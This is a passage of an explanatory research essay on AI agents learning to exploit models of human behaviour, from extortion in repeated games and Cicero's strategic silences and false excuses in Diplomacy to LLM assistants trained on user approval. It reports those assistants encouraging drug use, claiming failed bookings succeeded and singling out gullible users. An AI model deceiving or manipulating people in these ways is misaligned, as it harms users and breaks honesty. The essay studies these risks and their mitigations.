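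Against the harsher extortioner, cooperating in 10% fewer rounds cost the student about 1.1 cents a round and the program about 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' refusal to cooperate as punishment. More than half of all participants said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

A simpler habit, usually copying the program's last move, could explain much of the result. The students cooperated 81.1% of the time if the program had just cooperated, and 22.0% otherwise. A simulated person who follows only these two rates would cooperate about 37% of the time with the extortioners and 63% with the generous programs, close to what the students did. Resentment may be why people respond this way, but a model of people could predict most of the effect without representing resentment.

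Even this crude human model changes what an agent would learn. The table compares three strategies in Lu and colleagues' version of the game, each against two opponents. One opponent always gives the most profitable reply, and the other follows the students' two rates. The students played for different payoffs, so the comparison is only an illustration.

| Agent's strategy | Against the most profitable reply | Against the students' rates |
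|---|---|---|
| Extortion, as in the example | −0.71 | −1.51 |
| Always cooperate | −3.00 | −1.38 |
| Always defect | −2.00 | −1.56 |

An agent would learn extortion if trained against opponents who care only about their own payoff, but would learn to cooperate if trained against the second opponent. Each time it cooperates, it lowers its payoff by 1 in that round but raises the chance that the opponent cooperates in the next by 59 percentage points, which is worth about 1.18. Training with a more accurate simulator can therefore lead an agent to avoid intimidation.

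### When intimidation pays

A different reward could reverse that lesson. Hilbe and colleagues' extortioners earned less in total but still beat their human partners, so rewarding a program for finishing ahead would have favored extortion. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that when people played one another, those who used extortion also did better than their partners, but they earned less than generous players until the researchers gave them a €10 bonus. Their partners often defected in response to extortion, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative.

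Unequal power also helps extortion succeed. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* includes a treatment in which one player had more power and the others could be replaced. Powerful players who used extortion averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while powerful players who didn't use it averaged 22.1. The researchers identified the 13 extortioners from their play, so these players may have differed from the others in other ways too.

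In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that participants in their experiment tried to extort one another, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In the other games, attempts at extortion just made cooperation break down.

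The victim has some power because they can leave. In the earlier tilt example, a provocation that caused five hands of tilt on average had an expected net gain of 0.25. Suppose the person would otherwise have stayed for another 50 hands, earning the agent 1 a hand. If the provocation makes them even 0.5 percentage points more likely to leave immediately, the expected loss cancels the gain. A simulator that predicted anger correctly but never let the simulated person quit would train the agent to provoke people who, in reality, would leave.

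## Diplomacy agents that plan with a model of human play

In the board game Diplomacy, people who are cheated by an agent can stay in the game and punish it by helping its enemies. Seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. Anyone who captures 18 wins outright. Each turn, players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them all at once. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. Evenly matched units block each other, so a player without help makes little progress.

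In the full game, players negotiate privately in pairs before writing their orders, and their agreements aren't binding. In the no-press version, they can't talk and have to judge one another by their moves. For example, a player can support a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking. The order changes nothing on the board, but experienced players read it as an offer of friendship. Paquette, Lu and colleagues say in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) that players gain resources through "a mix of teamwork and betrayal".

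In Diplomacy, a betrayal, which players call a stab, works best against someone who has left a border undefended. The game meets three of the four conditions for learning state exploitation: an agent can make moves that affect trust, a trusting neighbour defends badly, and a game lasts long enough for the gains from a stab to make up for what the agent gave up by being friendly earlier. The remaining condition is that the human model responds to friendly and hostile moves as people do.

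Self-play without human data does badly in seven-player Diplomacy with people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* reports that DORA, an agent trained this way, was superhuman at a two-player version but averaged 13% of the score when it played with six people, slightly less than an equal share of 14.3%. An expert who reviewed its games said it didn't seem to allow for vindictiveness. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. DORA trained against copies of itself that had learned to maximise their own scores, so it had little chance to learn about spite.

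### Staying close to human play

Later agents used human-regularised planning, which looks for valuable moves but applies a penalty for departing from human habits. It starts with a network trained to imitate recorded games. This network gives τ(*a*), the probability that a person in the same position would choose action *a*. The agent's own policy, π, maximises

(expected value of π) − λ × *D*(π, τ).

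*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) over actions drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to actions that people rarely take. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

Let *Q*(*a*) be the value of action *a*, given the predicted moves of the other players. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help, so *Q*(*a*) − λ log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) must be the same for every action the policy uses. Solving for π gives

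π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

Suppose a player can either support a neighbour or stab him. People in this position choose support 90% of the time. The player's expected share of the final score, *Q*, is 0.3 for support and 0.4 for the stab.

| λ | Chance of a stab |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 23.2% |
| 0.03 | 75.7% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% |

The agent copies people almost exactly when λ is large, and nearly always takes the more valuable action, as a best response would, when λ is small. A move that people never make has a τ of zero, so the agent never plays it, whatever the value of λ.

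The same formula predicts what other people will do. Networks trained only to imitate people tend to play worse than those people, so an agent that relies on the networks' blunders will do worse against real players than it predicted. Giving some weight to expected value makes the simulated players less likely to throw away a good position. Since each player's best action depends on everyone else's, the program repeatedly adjusts its prediction for each player to fit its predictions for the others.

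### Diplodocus and the best response to imitation

Diplodocus is a no-press agent that trained by self-play, with every copy planning in this way. When it predicts a turn, it assumes that each player, itself included, has a λ of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, with equal probability. But after the first turn of the game, it always acts with a λ of 0.0001. Its designers explain that the other players don't know which λ it is using.

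This difference matters for betrayal. Suppose the stab in the example is worth only a tenth of a percentage point more than support. The other players in Diplodocus's plan would expect a stab about 36% of the time, averaged over the four types, but Diplodocus would stab more than 99.9% of the time. Nobody gave it a rule about treachery, but it acts on small advantages that a more human-like player would often pass up.

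The researchers tested four agents against people: two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and an agent called BRBot. Each agent played 50 games, always against six people. The 62 participants knew that one player in every game was an AI, but not which one.

| Agent | Training | Average score against people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play kept close to human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker penalty | 26% |
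| BRBot | Best response to imitations of people | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the results don't show a clear difference between BRBot and Diplodocus. The gap was wider against a mixture of other programs, where BRBot scored 18% and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

Of the four, BRBot comes closest to being trained purely against a human model. In training it played one power with λ set to zero, while near-exact imitations of people played the other six. Much of what it learned evidently worked on real people, since it scored well above an equal share.

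Three experts reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. One said that BRBot was "hyperactively" signalling friendship to everyone while staying ready to betray them when it had the chance. He thought this made it look duplicitous and that the signals were unlikely to work repeatedly. BRBot may have learned to do this because the imitations responded to its friendly moves without accounting for its similar moves toward everyone else. But the other two experts saw mostly random or nonsensical support orders, so the signals may have been poor play that looked like a tactic.

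### Cicero's messages

Cicero, which Meta released in 2022, plays the full game with conversation. Its language model learned from 12.9 million messages that people had sent during 40,408 games. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it connects messages to moves:

1. Cicero predicts the other players' moves from the board and its conversations with them, using human-regularised planning.
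2. It chooses its own best move against those predictions, with a small penalty for straying from what a person would do after the same conversation.
3. For the person it is about to message, it considers the moves that person might plausibly make and selects the one that would help Cicero most.
4. The language model writes possible messages that fit these two moves.
5. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, that clash with the planned moves, or that would lower Cicero's expected score.

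Cicero bases each message on the move it currently plans, so the message is usually honest about that move. The designers also tried to keep lies out of the data used to train the system to identify which moves a message refers to. They gave each turn a "lie score", which was high if the other player seemed likely to begin the next turn by complaining about having been lied to, and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

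Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. It averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for the people, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. One player said after a game that an account might be a bot, but nobody identified Cicero as one during the league.

Cicero learned to evaluate positions and moves through reinforcement learning. Simulating conversations as well would have taken too much computation, so its messages never earned a reward, unlike the replies of language models trained on users' approval. During play, Cicero's planning accounted for how a message might change the moves in the current turn, but not for how it might affect a relationship later in the game. Cicero therefore couldn't have learned to send friendly messages in order to betray someone three turns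 later.

However, Cicero's designers did intend its messages to persuade. Brown and colleagues write that two of the filters favour messages that make the other player more confident in Cicero's planned move and that influence them to Cicero's benefit. They acknowledge that someone could use similar technology to defraud people.

### An expert's account of the two agents

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero, gave Dharna and colleagues an account of playing with both agents. In one no-press game, he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of his home supply centres, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it. When Zijlstra took this as an offer to work together and left himself slightly open, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling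 attack.

This resembles the trust game, where an adversary repaid people generously before it cut their repayments. But that adversary gave up money to win trust, while Diplodocus may have given up nothing by supporting Zijlstra's units. If a unit has nothing better to do, a pointless support order and an order to hold can have the same value. The formula gives actions of equal value probabilities in proportion to τ, so Diplodocus could have supported Zijlstra's units just because people often do so in that position.

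Diplodocus could also have given the support orders because it had learned that people defend less carefully against a neighbour who seems friendly. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could run a removal test, retraining the agent with simulated people who ignore friendly support. If the agent still gave useless support orders, imitation would be enough to explain them.

The attack most likely came from planning. Diplodocus chooses its orders afresh each turn and acts on small advantages, so it would attack as soon as Zijlstra's defences made that worthwhile. An expert who reviewed the tournament noted that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn. Friendly imitation followed by an opportunistic attack would look like a long deception, even if no plan connected the two.

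Zijlstra also described how Diplodocus played Germany with unusually many fleets, which left its border with France weak. Most people playing France could have attacked but didn't, because they thought a naval Germany was no threat. This looks like error exploitation. A human model that predicted France's restraint would make the risk worth taking, and the agent wouldn't need to make France more trusting.

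Cicero's most suspicious habit was going silent. Zijlstra said it often stopped messaging a player when it planned to stab them or do something else they would dislike. The messages it could have sent were honest about the plan, so they all failed the filter that checks whether sending a message would help Cicero. For example, if Cicero told a neighbour about an attack, its model of human play would predict a stronger defence, and the attack's expected value would fall. Cicero also sometimes failed to reply to an ally who had rejected its preferred plan and suggested a worse one.

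Cicero's designers seem to have built in the silence, perhaps without foreseeing how it would look to other players, though Dharna and colleagues treat it as something Cicero learned. Bakhtin and colleagues added the filter because honest messages could reveal Cicero's plans to an enemy. The human model still mattered because it predicted how much harm an honest message would do. Turning off the filter and replaying the same positions would show how much of the silence depended on it.

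After such a silence, Cicero would often begin the next turn by apologising, saying it hadn't seen the other player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra said this worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't try it repeatedly on the same person. The victim would often excuse the move as a mistake and keep cooperating.

Zijlstra attributes the excuse to the training games, in which people often said something similar after a silence. The language model took the time since the last message as an input, so it could easily have learned the connection. A person who writes this may really have missed a message, but Cicero had received the message and acted against it. The main filters checked for nonsense, consistency with the planned moves and effects on the score, and a false excuse about the previous turn could pass all three.

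The last filter may also have helped to select the excuse. The language model could have written both an apology and an admission that Cicero had put its own interests first. If the human model predicted that the admission would end the cooperation that turn, the filter would have discarded it and might have kept the apology. Cicero would then have been exploiting people's readiness to forgive an accident, even though nobody had trained it to make excuses.

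All of this comes from Zijlstra's recollection alone. He knows both agents well, but he was also part of the team behind Cicero, and he doesn't say how often either agent did these things. The friendly support and sudden attack come from a single game. Cicero's code is public, so researchers could count its silences before attacks and its false apologies, then compare how victims behaved with and without an apology.

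### Stronger at strategy than at persuasion

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured Cicero's deception and persuasion over 24 games. People took 69 of the 168 seats and copies of Cicero took the other 99. The human players, recruited from Diplomacy forums, knew they were playing against an AI. They entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation and marked whether they thought each message they sent or received was a lie.

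Cicero won 20 of the games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if they had been as good as the people. Cicero's advantage is therefore real but smaller than it looks from the total. Cicero also ended with more supply centres on average than people playing the same power, although the difference was slight for Italy.

The researchers counted a broken commitment when a player promised a move and then didn't make it. They counted a successful persuasion when a player made a suggested move that wasn't in their original orders.

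| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

By these measures, Cicero broke its word less often than people did and was about half as persuasive. The figures for broken commitments are rough because a program identified them from the text. When the researchers checked a sample, only about half of the messages the program had flagged contained a broken commitment, and it had missed 29% of all the messages that contained one.

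The difference in persuasion may be partly because the participants knew they were playing against an AI. They could often tell which players were Cicero, and became better at it as the game went on. They marked about 5% of their own messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2% of those to other people. The same suggestion might have succeeded more often in the earlier league, where people assumed that it came from a person.

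Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, with three of the seven copies in each game able to send messages. The most useful kind of messaging gained those copies an estimated 0.2 supply centres, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero's strategy could evidently do well without conversation, at least against itself. But an excuse that works on a forgiving person might have no effect on another copy of Cicero.

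These results are compatible with Zijlstra's account. A player who says nothing before attacking breaks no explicit promise, and a false excuse about a missed message isn't a promise to make a move. The measure of broken commitments would count neither, so Cicero could keep more of its promises than people do and still mislead other players.

Cicero's language model was never rewarded for negotiating well, but an earlier agent's was. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to divide books, hats and balls with a partner when it couldn't see how much the partner valued each item. In training, the partner was a frozen network that imitated 5,808 conversations between people. The researchers found many cases in which their agents pretended to want a worthless item, then gave it up as a "compromise". In one, the agent valued only the hats but first asked for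 the books as well, and got the maximum score. People in the original conversations were generally honest, so the reward probably made this tactic more common, although Lewis and colleagues don't report how often it occurred before and after training. The agent bargained stubbornly, which worked less well with people. The strongest version, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before each message, averaged 8.3 points out of 10 against the imitation but only 4.6 against people. It reached a deal with the imitation 94% of the time and with people 57% of the time, because people often preferred getting nothing to giving in.

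## What the game evidence implies for more general AI systems

The bargaining agent learned its stubbornness from a simulated partner, and developers now train some chat assistants against simulated partners too. The game results suggest an argument about what those assistants might learn. It has three premises:

1. Training finds whatever in the other party raises the reward.
2. Developers increasingly train assistants on real or simulated users.
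3. Users have memories, moods and trust, and an assistant can affect all of them.

If all three hold, assistants will learn to manipulate people wherever manipulation pays.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is too strong. Game agents found only the weaknesses that their training opponents had and that their own moves could exploit, and real training setups often lacked one of the four conditions for state exploitation. The Leela networks, for instance, trained without a clock. Agents can also learn to exploit weaknesses in their training partners that people don't have, as the bargaining agent did. A more defensible premise is that training tends to reinforce any behaviour the agent happens to try that increases its reward against the training partner.

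The second premise is sounder. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why developers want to train on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up: the reactions are free, satisfied users use the product more, and the assistant can adapt to each person. Developers have traditionally relied on paid annotators, who can also be fooled. But an assistant usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, which makes more personal tricks possible.

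However, a user in training can supply either the replies or the reward. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the simulated users supplied only the replies. The reward came from two other language models, which read the whole conversation along with a description of what the user wanted. Flattering the user could raise the assistant's reward only if it also led these models to give a higher score. When the reward is the user's own thumbs up, flattery can raise it directly.

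The third premise is true of people but much less true of the programs that simulate them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who acted as customers of an automated service agent in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly where people would object. The human participants may also have shown less frustration than real customers would, because they were acting out requests that didn't matter to them.

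*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a similar problem in coding and writing tasks. The 24 simulators it tested missed some of the things real users do and produced behaviors that real users don't show.

Conversations with simulated users are also short. Suh and colleagues stopped each one after five exchanges, which was enough to cover 91% of the real conversations in their data. An assistant trained this way can't learn to win someone's trust over several weeks, because no simulated user returns for another conversation.

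Developers do have a reason to make simulators more human, because doing so produces better assistants. Suh and colleagues found that enlarging a simulator they had trained on real users' messages improved the resulting assistant, while enlarging a role-playing simulator did not. If other developers take the same approach, the third premise will become truer of simulated users as well.

### Assistants trained on users' approval

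Williams and colleagues tested the conclusion of the argument directly. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. In each round of training, the assistant talked to simulated users, and the researchers then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. They used four kinds of conversation, each lasting only one or two exchanges:

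- A user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approves of encouragement.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and only the assistant can see the error.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and gives higher ratings later if they try it and enjoy it.
- A user with strong political opinions asks a political question.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The assistant encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of choices that undecided users were considering, and agreed with extreme opinions. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

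These behaviours exploit people in different ways. Encouraging someone who already wants drugs is error exploitation, because the person judges the advice poorly from the start. Lying about a booking is closer to a bluff, since it relies on information the user can't see and could work on someone calm and careful. The third case is closest to state exploitation, because the assistant changes what the user does and then earns a better rating from the changed user. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

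In another experiment, only 2% of the users in the first kind of conversation were susceptible. The assistant still learned to encourage those users, but it gave everyone else appropriate advice. This works as a partial removal test because it shows how the same assistant behaves when the susceptibility is absent.

Even a small share of susceptible users can affect what training favours if the assistant can recognise them. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement gains one point of approval from each of them but loses one from anyone else. An assistant that encouraged everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per user. One that encouraged only the susceptible users would gain an average of 0.02, so training would slightly favour it. If the assistant had to rely on an imperfect clue, encouragement would still raise average approval as long as more than half of the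 users who showed the clue were susceptible. If 90% of susceptible users showed it, fewer than about 1.8% of other users could show it for this to hold.

In the experiment, the clue was easy to find because a language model had written traits such as gullibility into the susceptible users' backgrounds. The result also held when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility, but real users may give much noisier clues. The same arithmetic would apply to provoking the few chess players who may get frustrated after a loss and play much worse.

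All the users in the study were simulated, and the researchers chose which weaknesses to give them. The study therefore shows that a model will learn to exploit a weakness when doing so increases its reward, but it doesn't show how common such weaknesses are among real users. Williams and colleagues argue that some real people reward bad advice. They cite an experiment by Wen and others in which training on human ratings taught language models to mislead the raters about whether answers were correct.

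*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, and checked one of its results with people. In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches from the same product description, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and training reinforced the majority's choice. The customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check the claims.

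After training, one model's pitches beat its original ones about 56% of the time with the simulated customers. Real people preferred the new pitches at almost the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Even if every misleading pitch had won, and would otherwise have won half the time, they would account for 1.3 points of the model's 6-point gain over an even split. Most of the improvement must have come from pitches that the researchers' checks didn't flag.

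Both models' election messages also became somewhat more misleading, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for one model but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for the other. Training for an audience's approval can evidently increase deception, but the effect depends on the model and the task.

### Explanations optimised against a model of people

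An AI system can exploit a model of its users without holding a conversation. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied people who made decisions with advice from an AI system. In one task, participants predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime. The system gave a recommendation and explained it by listing how much each fact about the case had counted towards it.

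The experiment had three steps:

1. Li and Yin recorded between 42 and 80 people on each of four tasks, with 15 decisions per person. They fitted a small neural network that predicted a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation.
2. They chose a target decision for each case and adjusted the numbers in the explanation until the network predicted that decision. The new explanation still had to support the system's recommendation.
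3. They showed the altered explanations to new people.

To make people's decisions less fair, the researchers altered explanations to steer them toward predicting that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In another task, they steered people toward high income estimates for men and low ones for women. The altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair than standard explanations did on at least one measure in three of the four tasks, and the result in the fourth was borderline. People rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than the standard ones.

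The human model was small and fairly inaccurate. Its data covered 630 to 1,200 decisions per task, whereas each version of the original Maia learned from 12 million games. When the task was spotting media bias, the model predicted only 65% of people's yes-or-no decisions, yet this was one of the three tasks where the manipulation worked. The model had to predict only one decision at a time, so its errors couldn't build up.

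It also had no memory, so the method could find only error exploitation. Li and Yin chose the targets themselves, as Dezfouli and colleagues did in the laboratory tasks. Their results show how easily a fitted model of people can be used to influence them, but provide little evidence about whether a system would pursue such influence on its own.

### Manipulation on request

Experiments in which researchers simply tell a language model to influence people can show how well its tactics would work if training selected them, but not what the model would learn from training.

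In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help. The manipulative version had hidden instructions to steer the person towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics. Participants rated four options for an imaginary purchase or personal problem, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

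| | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful purchase | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful way of coping | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the assistant helpful (purchases) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the assistant helpful (personal problems) | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the manipulative one, but the gap is large either way. Adding the list of tactics did not increase the harm. It may have made the manipulation easier to notice, since 28.9% of the people who discussed purchases with the version with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% for the plain manipulative version.

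The last two rows matter most for training. With personal problems, people found the manipulative assistant almost exactly as helpful as the neutral one, so a reward based on their approval would barely have favoured the neutral assistant. With purchases, approval was about 11 percentage points higher for the neutral assistant, so users' ratings can sometimes discourage manipulation. But the purchases were hypothetical, so participants didn't experience the consequences of a bad choice.

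Newer models also persuade better than skilled people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters across 18,978 conversations. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a political position, the models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p.

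Much of this advantage seems to come from how much information the models gave. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The models' effect on political attitudes also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people recontacted five to ten months later.

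None of this involves provoking or frightening anyone, and the researchers told the models which strategy to use, so the results aren't evidence that training produces manipulation. However, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. A model trained to change minds would therefore lose little reward by making things up, unless something other than the listener checked its claims.

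### Where assistants differ from game players

In chess and two-player poker, the agent wins whatever the opponent loses. An assistant's reward can instead rise and fall with the user's success. If a coding assistant earns its reward when the program passes a fair set of tests, it gains nothing by making the programmer anxious. The argument from games is therefore much weaker for such an assistant than for one rewarded by ratings, sales or time spent in conversation. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains that people who rate replies often prefer agreeable ones, so training on ratings can favour what users say they like over what serves them in the long run.

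Other differences make the argument stronger. A poker agent can only fold, call or raise, and it can learn to upset people with those actions only by trial and error. An assistant can say anything, and it has already learned from human writing how people flatter, threaten and make each other feel guilty, so further training only has to make these tactics more common.

The formula from the Diplomacy agents shows how quickly that can happen. Developers often penalise a language model for straying from its starting behaviour, much as those agents were penalised for straying from human play. Suppose the starting model uses a manipulative tactic in one reply in 1,000, and the tactic adds 0.5 to the expected reward. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, the trained model would use the tactic in about 13% of replies, and with a λ of 0.05, in about 96%. The trained model would never use a tactic that the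 starting model never used.

Many starting models sometimes mislead people. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in simulated conversations, such as one in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Without being told to deceive, the models did so in about 26% of their turns, by the researchers' measures.

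Games also permit deception that other settings forbid. The rules allow bluffing in poker and betraying an ally in Diplomacy, so an agent that learns to do these things hasn't overcome a prohibition, unlike a booking assistant that learns to lie to customers. Game results therefore can't show whether an agent would keep obeying a prohibition when breaking it earned more reward. The experiments on approval give some evidence that it might not, because Williams and colleagues began with a model that had already learned to refuse most of the harmful behaviour that later earned it high ratings.

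### Restraints and what they cost

*Short reward horizons* stop an agent from learning tactics that earn reward only later, such as provoking tilt. But they don't prevent flattery and lies, which can earn reward immediately. The harmful assistants in Williams and colleagues' experiments were trained on conversations of one or two exchanges.

A short reward horizon can encourage an assistant to lie. Suppose a user gives +1 when told that a booking succeeded and −1 when told that it failed, but takes off three points on discovering a lie the next day. If the booking has failed and the reward covers only the conversation, lying earns 1 and honesty earns −1. If the reward also covers the next day, lying earns −2, so honesty is better. A short horizon also gives an assistant less reason to do anything that helps only later, such as teaching a student to solve a problem without the assistant's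 help.

Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with short horizons. They attribute this to unstable training and expect longer horizons to make manipulation more effective as methods improve.

Leaving emotions out of the simulator removes the reward for changing them. But the assistant also can't learn to deal well with an angry customer. Zhou and colleagues found that overly cooperative simulators made agents look more successful than they were with people. Leaving emotions out also wouldn't help if the reward came from real users, because the developer can't remove their emotions.

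A compromise is to let the simulated user get upset but base the reward on whether the user's problem was solved. The assistant would still learn that calming someone down can help solve the problem. Upsetting someone could raise its reward only if doing so helped solve the problem or fooled whoever judged the result.

*Penalising changes in the person's state* is more direct. In the tilt example, provoking someone had an expected net gain of 0.25, so any penalty above that would have stopped it. The difficulty is deciding which changes to penalise. Abdulhai and colleagues compare two measures that illustrate this: one adds up how much the listener's beliefs change, and the other measures how far those beliefs are from the truth. In this invented example, a buyer is 50% sure that a house has a garage, and it doesn't have one.

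| What the seller says | Buyer's belief afterwards | Change in belief | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no garage | 10% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| There is a garage | 90% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Nothing about a garage | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |

A penalty for any change in the listener's beliefs treats an honest seller and a liar alike, and favours a seller who keeps quiet. An assistant trained this way might learn to go silent at convenient moments, as Cicero did before its attacks. Penalising how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth would distinguish honesty from lying. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for deception and report 77.6% less deception than in other models trained to follow instructions. But the listener was another language model, so the result doesn't show that people would have been misled less.

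Moods can't be correct or incorrect the way beliefs about a garage can. A penalty on every change in mood would discourage a coach from calming a nervous speaker as well as a con artist from calming a suspicious victim. To allow the coaching, a designer would have to specify which changes are good for whom, perhaps by asking people in advance what help they want. Asking would work better for someone preparing a speech than for someone who wants encouragement to keep gambling.

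A ban on training against models of people would also prevent some beneficial uses. When Li and Yin used their method to steer people towards decisions that were probably correct, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks. The laboratory adversary that aimed for equal earnings built trust with the same early generosity as the adversary that exploited that trust.

*Filtering the training data* is another option. Williams and colleagues had a separate language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of travelling. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data.

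*Testing on real people* can catch what simulated users miss, provided the test measures the right thing. Satisfaction ratings would not have exposed the manipulative assistant that discussed personal problems in Sabour and colleagues' experiment. A better test records, as that experiment did, whether people ended up with the option that suited them, and compares the result with a neutral assistant's. Standard written tests for flattery and abusive language are a poor substitute. Williams and colleagues' harmful assistants often scored about the same on them as the original model, and the one that targeted 2% of users showed no difference.

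Rare victims are hard to find in any test. If 2% of users are susceptible, a test with 50 people has a 36% chance of including none of them. A test with 283 people, as in Suh and colleagues' user study, would include about six, too few to noticeably change the average result. Researchers would have to look at individual conversations or recruit people likely to be susceptible.

Deliberately recruiting vulnerable people raises an ethical problem. To protect participants, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with health conditions that might make them vulnerable to distress, and they made the decisions hypothetical. Both precautions were reasonable, but they make a test less likely to find the harm that matters most. Researchers can try the assistant on simulated vulnerable users first, though the result depends on how accurate the simulation is.
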